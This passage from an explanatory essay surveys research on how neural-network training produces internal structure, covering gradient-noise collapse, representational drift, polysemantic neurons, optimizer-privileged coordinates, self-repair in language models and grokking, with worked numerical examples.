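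Neurons can behave like this because of how their weights interact. A neuron usually outputs zero when its total input is zero. If all its incoming and outgoing weights are also zero, no example produces a gradient for any of them, so SGD never changes them. As the weights approach zero, the gradient and the noise both shrink in proportion to them. Chen and colleagues call a region that SGD cannot leave an invariant set. The region where all of a neuron's weights are zero is one example. Another is the region where two neurons have identical incoming and outgoing weights, since they always receive the same updates.

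The attraction of training toward these sets is called stochastic collapse. In one example, the loss is ¼(θ² − μ)². With μ = 0.1, the best values of θ are about 0.32 and −0.32, and zero is a local maximum of the loss. Yet with a noise strength of ζ = 0.6, the weight still collapses to zero. A single neuron trained with label noise collapses when the noise is strong enough relative to the signal in the data. Noise can therefore override weak pressure from the objective, as chance overrides weak selection in small populations, but it pushes training in a particular direction, toward these sets.

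Chen and colleagues looked for collapse in two image-recognition networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. After long training, many layers contained large groups of neurons with nearly identical incoming and outgoing weights. Higher learning rates generally left fewer independent neurons. At a high learning rate, the number of independent neurons kept falling after the training loss and test accuracy had leveled off. Networks that spent longer in this phase were more accurate once the learning rate dropped.

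These results fit the theory but don't isolate noise as the cause, because a higher learning rate also makes each step larger. Changing the batch size is a cleaner test. The theory's noise term shrinks as batches grow, but larger or smaller batches had complicated effects on the number of independent neurons.

Collapse can be temporary. If the noise in the example above stopped after 50 units of time, a typical weight would take about 40 more units to grow back to its original size. A weight that had shrunk further would take longer.

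*Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar, 2026) proves a similar simplification for very wide two-layer networks. It analyzes training with weight decay and random noise of the same size added to every weight. As the noise shrinks toward zero, the neurons line up along a limited number of directions, however wide the network is. The maximum number depends on how many ways a flat boundary can divide the training inputs into two groups. Weight decay counts as part of the objective, so this loss of variety is at least partly selected for.

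### Wandering that leaves the output unchanged

The evidence of neutral drift inside networks is better. Neuroscientists have found that the brain's response to a smell can change over days while the animal still identifies the smell correctly. *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) defines representational drift as a change in internal activity that does not tend to reverse and does not affect performance.

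*Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (Pashakhanloo and Koulakov, 2023) shows how SGD can cause a network's representation to drift. In the paper, a linear network learns to reproduce its input, one example at a time, with a penalty on large weights. At the best solution, the penalty shrinks the weights and the examples enlarge them, but these effects cancel only on average, so individual examples keep disturbing the weights. Without the penalty, these disturbances would disappear at the best solution.

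When the weights are exactly on the set of best solutions, each training example pushes them directly away from it. Once they are slightly off the set, the next example also pushes them slightly along it. Gradient descent keeps returning the weights to the set, but nothing reverses their motion along it, so they follow a random walk. The network's internal representations slowly rotate while the loss fluctuates around its minimum. Representations of inputs that occur more often in training drift more slowly.

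In a simple case of such a rotation, an input activates only the first of two hidden neurons early in training, with activity (1, 0), and later activates both equally, with activity of about (0.71, 0.71). The next layer's weights rotate to match, so the output stays the same. A researcher who labeled the first neuron early on might later find that the label no longer fits.

This is neutral drift, but it does not produce a new disposition, because these rotations leave the output unchanged for every input, including inputs that never occurred in training. Moving along the flat direction in the two-weight network, by contrast, changes the response to (1, −1). Neutral drift can alter behavior by itself only if it follows a direction that preserves the outputs on training inputs but changes some others, and gradient noise moves a network less easily along such directions.

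In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) arranged a two-layer linear network's internal representations of a set of items into the shape of an elephant while keeping its output correct. The freedom to vary representations without affecting the task shrinks sharply if the network must also be robust to noise in its weights. The representations must then reflect the structure of the task, though they can still be rotated or reflected. Noise that drives training toward robust solutions would therefore leave less room for arbitrary internal structure.

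Representational drift also occurs beyond this linear case. *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (2025) found that drift depends on the data in some of the same ways across several architectures and learning rules. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026) found structured drift in image-recognition and recurrent networks that learned a series of tasks. But each new task brought a new objective, so gradient noise was not the only thing changing those networks.

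### A direct test of neutral drift

Danovski, Soriano and Lacasa (2024) tested whether neutral drift could explain why nearly identical training runs move apart (*Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training*). Their network had 83 weights and learned to classify iris flowers from four measurements. They copied its starting weights several times, changed each weight in the copies by at most one part in a hundred million, and trained each copy. The loss curves coincided, but the distances between the networks tended to grow.

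Danovski and colleagues considered whether the weights were wandering along flat directions. They compared the total distance each weight traveled with how far it ended from its starting value, relative to the size of that value. A randomly wandering weight has a path much longer than its final displacement. For example, 10,000 steps of 0.01 in random directions cover a distance of 100 but typically end only about 1 from the start. They found no weights with a long path and a small displacement. Path length and displacement rose together, so they judged simple neutral drift unlikely.

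They thought the loss function was a more plausible cause. Cross-entropy, a standard loss for classification, keeps falling as a network becomes more confident in its correct answers, so the weights keep growing after the network has learned to classify the flowers. Runs whose weights grow in slightly different directions move apart. If this is the cause, the continued movement still improves the objective.

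This experiment provides little evidence about gradient noise, because every update used the full training set, so nothing pushed the weights along a perfectly flat direction. Repeating the comparison with small batches would test noise-driven drift much better, although the steady outward growth could still hide a smaller random component.

### Large steps can favor sparse or dense solutions

A learning rate can bias the result even without random batches. *Mind the Drift* (Sanyal, Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) studies diagonal linear networks, in which each coefficient is the product of two weights. As in the network with the output w1·w2·x, each step multiplies the imbalance between the paired weights by 1 − z², where z is now the learning rate times the slope for that coefficient. The paper calls the accumulated shrinkage the Gain. Another accumulated effect, the Drift, depends on the sign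 of z. This third meaning of "drift" is unrelated to random wandering.

If z alternates between 0.5 and −0.5, each step adds about 0.29 to the Gain, but the contributions to the Drift are about 0.10 and −0.10, so they cancel. Large learning rates can make the weights overshoot and oscillate, and the Gain then keeps growing while the Drift stays about the same.

In one example, three coefficients must satisfy √2·β1 + β3 = 3.1 and √2·β2 + β3 = 3.1. A sparse solution, with β3 at 3.1 and the others at zero, fits perfectly. So does a dense solution, with β1 and β2 at about 2.19 and β3 at zero. At a learning rate of 0.3, the Drift largely offset the Gain, and training ended closer to the sparse solution. At 0.4, the weights oscillated and the result was denser. Changing only the learning rate could therefore produce a model that relies on different inputs.

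Sanyal and colleagues also trained a small image transformer with Muon. The Drift leveled off while the Gain kept growing, as one would expect from their theory. They treat this as only tentative evidence, because Muon's updates differ from those in the theory. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (2026) extends the analysis to deeper networks and finds that the bias depends on the learning rate and the whole path of training. The objective and the starting weights are therefore not enough to predict which solution training reaches.

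### Does noise build complexity?

Noise mostly makes networks simpler in the settings that researchers understand best. It makes neurons vanish or become copies of one another, and it can remove traces of the starting weights. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues found in *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (2026) that label noise moves a network from a "lazy" regime, where the weights stay close to their starting values, to a "rich" one, where the network learns features from the data. Noise may therefore help a network acquire structure, but that structure comes from the task rather than from the noise.

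The exceptions aren't examples of unselected complexity either. A sharper solution is more sensitive to changes in its weights, and a denser one uses more inputs, but neither has to contain many parts that depend on one another. Representational drift rearranges existing structure without adding to it.

How much this matters in large models is uncertain. Most of the proofs concern linear or two-layer networks, often with label noise or very small learning rates. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) cites experiments in which image-recognition networks and transformers that switched from high to low noise during training reached the same solution as networks trained with low noise throughout. This is hard to reconcile with the lasting benefit of a long noisy phase in Chen and colleagues' experiments, and suggests that the effect of noise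 depends heavily on the training setup.

Noise could still contribute to a ratchet by supplying the bias toward damage that gradient descent lacks. If one part of a network masks damage to another, the objective no longer selects for preserving the second part, so its μ is close to zero. The logarithm of its weights then changes at a rate of about −ζ²/2, which is negative for any amount of noise. But if the masking is perfect on every training example, no example produces a gradient on the second part, so ζ is zero too. Gradient noise then can't damage that part, and only something like weight decay would shrink its weights.

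## Which internal structures form although no objective favours them?

Gradient noise mostly simplifies networks, so it probably doesn't produce elaborate structure. Yet researchers who look inside trained networks often find structure that the task doesn't seem to need. They have studied four cases closely enough to suggest an origin. Some neurons serve unrelated purposes, some respond mainly to one kind of image for no obvious reason, some coordinates carry unusually large values, and some networks use a jumbled internal structure to draw a simple picture.

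### Neurons with unrelated jobs

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as whether a text is in French. A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features and monosemantic if it responds to only one. The standard explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons.

Superposition can lower the loss. Suppose one neuron must carry two features, each present in 1 percent of inputs, independently of the other. If the neuron carries only the first, the network misses the second in 1 percent of inputs, for an average squared error of 0.01. If the neuron instead takes the value +1 for the first feature and −1 for the second, the next layer can distinguish them by sign. This fails only when both are present and cancel out, which happens in one input in 10,000. The squared error is then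 2, so the average over all inputs is 0.0002. Sharing the neuron makes the average error 50 times smaller, so training would select for it.

This works well only if the next layer is nonlinear. A layer that cuts off negative values recovers both features almost perfectly when they are rare, while a linear layer leaves at least half of each feature's variation unexplained, as Shi, Li and colleagues explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026). *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that neurons in small trained networks became more polysemantic as features became rarer. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) calculates how a network should divide its limited dimensions among features that differ in rarity and importance.

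Lecomte and colleagues (2024) gave a different explanation in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, which applies even when there are enough neurons for every feature. They call the result incidental polysemanticity. In their toy model, each input contains one feature and the network has to reproduce it. The random starting weights link every feature weakly to every neuron. The objective includes a penalty on the neurons' total activity, which pulls every weight toward zero at the same constant rate. The error pushes each weight up in proportion to its current size, so a weight grows only if it exceeds a threshold:

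threshold = λ / (1 − s)

Here λ is the strength of the penalty and s is the sum of one feature's squared weights. If λ is 0.01 and s is 0.9, the threshold is 0.1, so a weight of 0.2 grows and a weight of 0.05 shrinks. As s approaches 1, the threshold rises and eliminates weights one by one until only one remains. Each feature usually ends up on the neuron it happened to be most strongly linked to at the start.

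Two features collide if the same neuron has the strongest link to both. With m neurons, any pair of features has a 1/m chance of colliding, and n features form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. In half the collisions, the two weights have the same sign, so the features interfere and only the larger weight survives. In the other half, the neuron represents one feature with positive values and the other with negative values, so both can remain. The expected number of shared neurons is therefore about n²/(4m). For 256 features, that is about 64 shared neurons in a layer of 256, 16 in a layer of 1,024 and 4 in a layer of 4,096. Experiments over this range matched the formula fairly well.

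The penalty selects for putting each feature on a single neuron, but the loss is the same whether two features share a neuron or have separate ones. Which features share a neuron depends on the starting weights, so the sharing is a leftover. A new seed should still produce about as many shared neurons. Unlike the leftover in the two-weight network, this one begins as a faint tendency that training amplifies. Lecomte and colleagues also found that noise in the neurons' activity can cause incidental sharing.

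The toy model assumes that two features never occur together. If they later began to, their values would cancel, and the objective would favor separating them. But by then each feature's links to the other neurons would have shrunk almost to zero, and the error pushes such small weights up only very weakly. The features could therefore keep sharing a neuron even after this became slightly harmful.

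It is hard to predict from toy models how common either kind of sharing is in practice. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), neurons became more polysemantic as features became more common, the opposite of the trend in the earlier toy models.

### How orderly are the neurons of large models?

Late in 2026, several researchers reported that neurons in large language models are much more orderly than most of the field had assumed. In the October essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that about 90 percent of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7 percent or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are still unexplained. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on how much weak activity one counts and what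 one considers a single job.

Cammarata thinks that most neurons that seem mixed started with one job and gradually extended it. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The essay also revisits InceptionV1, an image network that supplied some of the best-known evidence for superposition. Researchers could make sense of almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Improvements to the architecture made 99 to 100 percent of them easy to interpret, with no change in the network's size or training data, so a shortage of neurons can't have been the only reason they were hard to interpret.

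*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons contribute to a model's output instead of what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model activates on seemingly unrelated questions about a password-cracking tool and the author of a Gospel. In both cases it makes the model more likely to answer "John" (the tool is called John the Ripper). In the cases the researchers sampled at Anthropic, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

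Words with several meanings can also make neurons look more mixed than they are. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) compared neuron activity for 407 such words in nine models. Activity overlapped more between different meanings of the same word, such as "bank" for a lender and a riverside, than between different words with the same meaning. A neuron that responds to both kinds of bank may therefore be detecting the word itself.

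These findings make arbitrary sharing look less common, but they may miss the kind in Lecomte and colleagues' toy model, where a shared neuron carries one feature on its positive side and another on its negative side. Cammarata's method would count such a neuron as two poles with one function each. The neuron would also never contribute two concepts at once, so it would probably not add to Shone and Dunlap's 1 percent. Counting neurons whose two sides do unrelated things would better test for incidental polysemanticity.

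Other researchers have asked how many neurons a model needs at any moment. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to separate mixed features. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues studied a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text to a few of its many groups of neurons. Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of the activity in the chosen groups raised the loss by only 2.9 percent. Most neurons had one dominant role, though some were polysemantic.

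*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous reply by inneratom-ai (2026), applied the same limit on the loss to 23 open models. From the smallest to the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each piece of text fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. In two mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the models sort text into groups. These counts don't contradict Cammarata's main estimate, because a model can need many neurons even if each has a single job.

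### Neurons that prefer one class

Networks that learn to classify images usually contain neurons that respond mainly to one class, such as dogs. Researchers measure this with a selectivity index, (a − b)/(a + b), where a is a neuron's average activity for the class that activates it most and b is its average for all the others. A neuron that averages 3 for dogs and 1 for everything else scores 0.5.

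Switching off (ablating) class-selective neurons often barely reduces a network's accuracy. But this test can mislead if other neurons do the same job, and it can't show whether the network needed to develop selectivity. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore added a selectivity penalty to the loss from the start of training, using 20 seeds for each penalty strength. In a ResNet18 network, a penalty of strength 1 lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy on new images from 51.6 to 53.6 percent. A penalty of strength 3 lowered selectivity to 0.12, with about the same accuracy as no penalty. Even the weakest reward for selectivity reduced accuracy.

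The penalty might have just moved selectivity from single neurons to combinations of them. Leavitt and Morcos looked for the most selective combination they could find, and its selectivity had fallen too.

These results don't rule out that the original training selected for selectivity. Training lowers the loss on the training images, but the accuracies were measured on other images. Selectivity could have lowered the training loss, and been selected for that reason, while making the network less accurate on the other images.

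*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) tracked selectivity in a larger network, ResNet-50. In the early and middle layers, selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch (one pass through the training data), fell over the next few and then leveled off. Penalizing selectivity at strength 20 from the start of training reduced accuracy on both training and new images. Introducing the same penalty after one to five epochs hardly changed accuracy.

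Ranadive and colleagues suggest that a young network is nearly linear, so its early layers can learn crude shortcuts, which later layers reuse, to the answer. As evidence, they report that early and late layers represented images similarly at first and then diverged. They use the term "vestigial" for the selectivity that remains after training.

The penalty experiment is weaker evidence that early selectivity is necessary. A penalty of strength 1 made little difference no matter when it began, so the network could do without some of its early selectivity. A very strong penalty may also disrupt a barely trained network in other ways. Penalizing and rewarding selectivity both caused the network to predict some classes too often during the first few epochs.

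If the vestige explanation is right, training favoured selective neurons in the first epoch and then stopped, and the remaining selectivity is close to neutral. On this explanation, the selectivity did not arise by neutral drift or carry over from the starting weights, and the same pattern appeared in networks with different starting weights. The later layers seem to have relied on the selective neurons at first, but that reliance faded instead of accumulating as it would in a ratchet. The neurons still have many separate preferences that most of the network can do without.

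### Coordinates that the optimizer singles out

The layers of a transformer pass information through the residual stream, a long list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. In principle, no position in the list is special. Apart from some details of the architecture, rotating the whole space of possible lists wouldn't change the output if the weights that read and write the list rotated to match, as in representational drift. Weight decay wouldn't favor either version, because a rotation preserves the total squared size of the weights.

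In trained transformers, some individual coordinates of the residual stream have far larger values than a random direction would. Elhage and colleagues (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tentatively attribute this to the Adam optimizer, which divides each weight's update by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients.

A single step shows how this makes the choice of coordinates matter. If the gradient is (0.8, 0.6), plain gradient descent moves the weights in the opposite direction, along (−0.8, −0.6). On its first step, Adam divides each number by its own size, so both weights move equally, along (−1, −1). If the coordinates were rotated so that the same gradient became (1, 0), Adam would move directly against the gradient. Plain gradient descent takes the same step in both coordinate systems.

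The special coordinates thus probably result from a bias in the optimizer. They should reappear when the model is retrained with a new seed, and weaken with an optimizer that treats all directions alike. They extend through the whole network but are not complex, because a single rotation applied consistently to the weights would spread the large values over many coordinates without changing what the model does.

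### Two networks that draw the same skull

Picbreeder was a website where visitors bred pictures. Each picture came from a small network that took a pixel's position and returned its color. Visitors saw 15 pictures, chose one or more as parents, and received a new generation with random changes to the networks' weights and structure. Nobody set a target, but one line of descent led to a nearly symmetrical skull.

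In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) took the architecture of the skull network, arranged it in layers, gave it new random weights and trained it with SGD to copy the picture. The copy looked identical. Each network's only input is position, so they could draw each neuron's activity as a picture and compare the two networks internally.

In the evolved network, symmetry appeared in the early layers and later neurons built on it. The network had separate neurons for the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth, and only 24 different patterns in all. The trained network had far more patterns, many finely detailed and nothing like a skull, and symmetry appeared only at the output. Changing certain single weights in the evolved network opened the mouth or made one eye wink, while such changes in the trained network distorted the whole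 picture.

Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organization a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts of the network handle what could be one concept, such as the shape shared by both sides of the face. It is entangled because changing one thing also changes others that should be independent. They found the same contrast in two other Picbreeder images and also found disorder in networks with a more standard type of neuron.

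Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network is orderly in some other set of coordinates, which a suitable rotation would reveal. They looked at an alternative set and also changed the weights in random directions, which doesn't depend on any choice of coordinates. The trained network's skull image still lost its structure, while the evolved network's still varied in meaningful ways.

The comparison is less informative about the cause, because the two networks differed in the method of search, in whether there was a fixed target, and in whether the structure could grow. Picbreeder's visitors may also have selected for order indirectly, since people were more likely to choose the descendants of a network whose random changes produced good pictures. Kumar and colleagues don't attribute the disorder to SGD alone, and expect similar disorder from evolutionary algorithms that pursue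 a single target. On this reading, the disorder needs no special cause, because the random starting weights are disorderly and the objective of matching the picture doesn't favour order.

The orderly neurons in large models don't rule out fracture, because two neurons could each have one clear function and still perform the same function in different contexts. Kumar and colleagues argue that studying neurons one at a time draws attention away from this kind of problem.

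Of the four structures, only the trained skull plausibly counts as complex, with many parts that depend on one another. A great many patterns have to combine correctly to produce the picture, and changing almost any weight spoils it. The objective selected for the picture, and so for parts that fit together, but not for so many parts, since the evolved network produced the picture with 24 patterns. The result resembles the fungal proton pump, which also came to need more parts than its job required, but the history may be quite different. Nobody has shown that the trained network first drew the skull simply and then accumulated dependencies. Its starting weights could have supplied a jumble of patterns that training then made work together.

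This complexity is also not a disposition, because the two networks give the same response to every pixel. They differ only in what happens when someone changes their weights. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point that two representations can match in everything an observer sees and still differ under intervention. Further training is one such intervention, and the same small correction might adjust the mouth in one network and distort the whole face in the other. If language models contain similar disorder, later training could change behavior that its objective did not target.

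There is little evidence that training produces internal structures that no objective favours. When Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-3, a model from 2020, to add 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, it correctly answered 9 in all three trials. For 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it wrongly answered 10 every time. The model may have had separate mechanisms for adding different things, but nobody inspected its internals, and one pair of questions is a small sample. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that such errors become subtle or disappear in larger models. Any such separation may be gone in those models, or just harder to detect from their answers.

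## Do networks come to depend on parts they never needed?

Nobody knows whether the trained skull network's extra parts accumulated one dependency at a time, as in constructive neutral evolution. Researchers have studied pieces of that process in neural networks, such as the masking of damage, but mostly in work on other questions.

### Backups inside language models

Each layer of a transformer contains neurons and attention heads, which bring in information from earlier in the text. Because every part adds its output to the residual stream, researchers can estimate how much a part directly contributes to the score, or logit, of a possible next word. If they disable a part and the logit falls by less than that contribution, other parts have made up some of the difference, an effect called self-repair.

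McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied how a language model with 7 billion weights compensates when a layer is disabled. They used factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played, and disabled one attention layer at a time by replacing its output with the output it gave on a different prompt. A later attention layer often contributed more than before. Some late layers of neurons, which normally lower the score (logit) of the leading answer, lowered it less. When the disabled layer was in the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost score.

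A model never loses a layer in normal use, so the ability to cope without one seems to waste weights. This model was trained without dropout, which had earlier been suggested as the cause. Dropout switches off random parts of a network at each training step and so rewards the network for coping without them. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent may sometimes break parts by itself, which would make backups useful during training.

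Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, disabled single heads in several families of models as the models processed ordinary text. The rest of the model usually made up for only part of the loss, though the amount varied greatly from word to word and sometimes exceeded the loss. Some of this repair was a side effect of normalization, which rescales the residual stream before the output. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, so the rescaling amplifies whatever is left. By a rough estimate, this makes up for about 30 percent of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda also discuss the possibility that each layer improves on a running prediction. If so, a later layer would do work that an earlier one had left undone, and the backup would be a by-product of how the model normally works.

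Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that what looks like repair usually comes from parts that were already opposing the damaged part. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that accounted for more than half of the verdict. When they turned down these neurons' signal in stages, 68 of the 81 small units they tested changed roughly in proportion to the signal, and 52 of those worked against it. A backup that switches on only in an emergency would instead have done nothing at first and then activated abruptly.

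Suppose a counterweight contributes 0.1 − 0.3λ, where λ is 1 in the intact model and 0 when the signal is removed. Removing the signal raises the counterweight's contribution from −0.2 to 0.1. This looks like repair, but the counterweight follows the same rule throughout. Ahmad and colleagues chose units with a clear link to words for truth or falsehood, so their counts may not be typical of whole networks.

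A ratchet can start with either kind of compensation, because both reduce the damage's effect on the objective. Language models therefore have excess capacity, and at least part of it arose without being useful as protection.

### How much damage can a backup hide?

Suppose part A should contribute 1 to the output but contributes only a, and a backup B supplies a fixed share m of any shortfall. The remaining error is (1 − m)(1 − a). If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient pushing A back toward full strength has size (1 − m)²(1 − a). When B supplies 70 percent of the shortfall, the error is 30 percent of what it would be without B, but the gradient is only 9 percent of what it would be.

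If weight decay with a setting of 0.1 acts on A while B stays fixed, A settles at a strength of (1 − m)² / ((1 − m)² + 0.1):

| Share of damage B masks | Final strength of A | Output with B | Output if B is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 70% | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With 90 percent masking, the network performs exactly as well as it would with no backup, but it now fails without B. The result resembles the two proteins that came to need each other. But the weight-decay penalty selected for A's decline, so the process is not neutral.

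A also recovers faster than it decays, which is the opposite of what a ratchet would require. With a learning rate of 0.1 and complete masking, A takes about 69 steps to lose half its strength. If B then disappears, A regains half of what it lost in about 6 steps. Gradient descent moves directly toward repair, whereas a genome has to wait for a lucky mutation.

Frank (2023), in *Robustness and complexity*, gives an engineering example where cost also drives the decline. Once data-storage systems spread partly redundant copies across many disks, the failure of one disk mattered less, so designers switched to cheaper, less reliable disks that would perform poorly without the redundancy. Frank argues that added protection makes biological systems irreversibly more complex in a similar way. He draws a parallel with deep neural networks but does not test the parallel in one.

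Masking may also be weaker in larger models. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a model should complete with "Mary". They disabled attention heads that retrieve the right name until the heads' direct contribution had fallen by 0.5 logits. A model with 410 million weights compensated for the whole drop, but a model from the same family with 12 billion weights was still left with a drop of about 0.38 logits. By the formula above, masking this weak would leave nearly 60 percent of the normal pressure to repair.

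The smaller model's counterweights normally took 1.1 logits off the right answer's lead over the wrong one, compared with 0.2 in the larger model, so the smaller model had much more suppression to release. Gupta and colleagues suggest that small models overshoot in their middle layers and then need correction, while large models form the answer more directly. The trend comes from one narrow task, and McGrath and colleagues found substantial repair in a 7-billion-weight model on a different task.

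Training can also increase self-repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that self-repair of one head grew as researchers fine-tuned a model on a similar name-completion task. The researchers suspect that dropout and a growing number of backup heads were responsible. More backup could hide more damage, but this result doesn't show that any damage followed.

### One job shared among many paths

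A network can also come to depend on extra parts even if it is never damaged. Suppose n parallel paths carry the same signal and their strengths must add up to 1. One path could carry the whole signal, and removing the others would then have no effect. But weight decay penalizes the sum of the squared strengths, which is 1 for a single path and only 1/n if each path has a strength of 1/n. Training therefore gradually spreads the signal evenly across the paths, and the network comes to depend on all of them.

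If there are ten paths, each has a strength of 0.1, ignoring the slight shortfall that weight decay causes. Removing one path leaves an error of 0.1 and a loss of 0.005. Removing five raises the loss to 0.125. The network now depends on all ten paths, although it never needed more than one.

Training selected for the sharing because it lowers the penalty, and the resulting dependence is easy to undo, so this is not a ratchet. If someone deletes a path and training continues at a learning rate of 0.1, the other nine paths close 90 percent of the gap in a single step.

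Even the preference for sharing depends on how the paths are built. In a deep network, a path's strength is often the product of weights in successive layers. If those weights are as small as possible for the strength they produce, the penalties are:

| Weights multiplied along each path | Sum of squares, one path | Sum of squares, ten equal paths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 6.5 |

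Weight decay spreads the job across paths if each path has one weight, and concentrates it on a single path if each has three. If each path has two weights, the loss is the same however the job is divided, so the division could be left over from the start of training.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) found a real case of sharing in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* They trained small transformers on sequences that showed two labeled characters and then repeated one, and the network had to give its label. Because the labels changed from sequence to sequence, the network had to look back and copy the right one. A head that finds an earlier match and copies what came after it is called an induction head.

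The network was trained without dropout, and all eight heads in its second layer learned to do this to some extent. Singh and colleagues then trained it again from the same starting weights with only one of these heads active. Whichever head they chose, the network learned the training task almost perfectly, but more slowly. In the network trained with all eight, the strongest head reached only about 98 percent accuracy when the others were turned off, compared with 99.99 percent for the full network. The full network had come to depend slightly on heads it could have done without.

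This reliance probably wasn't neutral either. The extra heads seem to have helped the network lower its loss faster, so updates would have strengthened them. Training can select for a part even if the network's final performance doesn't depend on having it.

### What clears unneeded structure away

Weight decay can also remove parts that a network no longer needs. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, where counting returns to 0 after 112. The network saw 30 percent of the possible pairs and memorized the answers within about 1,400 epochs. Over the next 8,000 epochs it developed a general method that represents numbers as rotations around a circle and combines the rotations. Weight decay then removed the memorized answers during a cleanup phase that lasted until about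 epoch 14,000.

Accuracy on new pairs jumped only during the cleanup. Researchers call such a late jump grokking. The jump did not happen without weight decay or some other form of regularization, meaning a pressure toward simpler or more robust solutions. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) reports the same phases on related mathematical tasks and also reports grokking with dropout.

The cleaned-up network still seemed partly redundant. It used rotations at five frequencies, although in principle one is enough to give the right answer the highest score. But removing any of the five raised the loss considerably. With only one frequency, the nearest wrong answer would score 99.8 percent as high as the right one. Combining frequencies widens that gap, which lowers the loss, so training favored keeping several.

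Networks can also abandon a general solution after learning it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes an explanation of grokking in which the memorized and general solutions compete, and weight decay favors whichever works with smaller weights. With very little data, that is the memorized solution. The explanation therefore predicted that a network would return to memorizing if training continued on a small enough dataset. Experiments confirmed this "ungrokking", which a strong ratchet would have prevented.

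Some structure that looks wasteful survives weight decay. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven language model families, each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer added to the residual stream. In OLMo 7B, they found no consistent sign of this cancellation after 5 percent of pretraining, but it had appeared by 21 percent and kept getting stronger.

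Patrawala and colleagues suggest that layers add candidate features and the next layer cancels the unsuitable ones. In support, they found more cancellation on numbers, dates and punctuation, which depend heavily on context. If they are right, the objective selected for the cancellation. However, a ratchet could produce a similar pattern, because layers that have adapted to each other's corrections would work badly without those corrections. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models don't show the pattern, so language models can work without it, but those models also differ in other ways.

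Developers sometimes prune weights or heads that seem unimportant, which is risky because a backup head can seem unimportant while the main heads still work. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examined GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, including three main heads for a name-completion task and eight known backups. Ranking heads by the harm from removing each one alone placed a backup above an ordinary head only 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Ranking them by how much more important each became after the main heads were removed raised this to 94 percent.

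The backups matter little in the intact model, which is also evidence against a ratchet in GPT-2 small. If the main heads had decayed while the backups compensated for them, removing a backup would do obvious harm. The model seems to have the excess capacity without having come to depend much on it.

### Why some early accidents last

Some effects of early training are hard to reverse. Image-recognition networks trained only on blurred pictures at first can remain less accurate even after long training on sharp ones. Researchers call the early phase a critical learning period, by analogy with animals whose vision never fully recovers from early deprivation. Networks trained on a long series of tasks can also become worse at learning new ones, a problem called loss of plasticity.

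Networks lose plasticity partly because some neurons stop responding to any input. These neurons then receive no gradient, much like neurons after stochastic collapse. This could make the change in the example with A and B irreversible, which it otherwise isn't. If A's neurons went completely silent while B masked their absence, gradient descent could not reactivate them after B disappeared. The network would have to rebuild A's function in other neurons, if it had the capacity.

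Neutral changes can also last because they become useful later. Frank describes Hsp90, a protein that helps other proteins fold correctly. It makes many mutations in those proteins harmless, so the mutations accumulate, and some may help when the environment changes.

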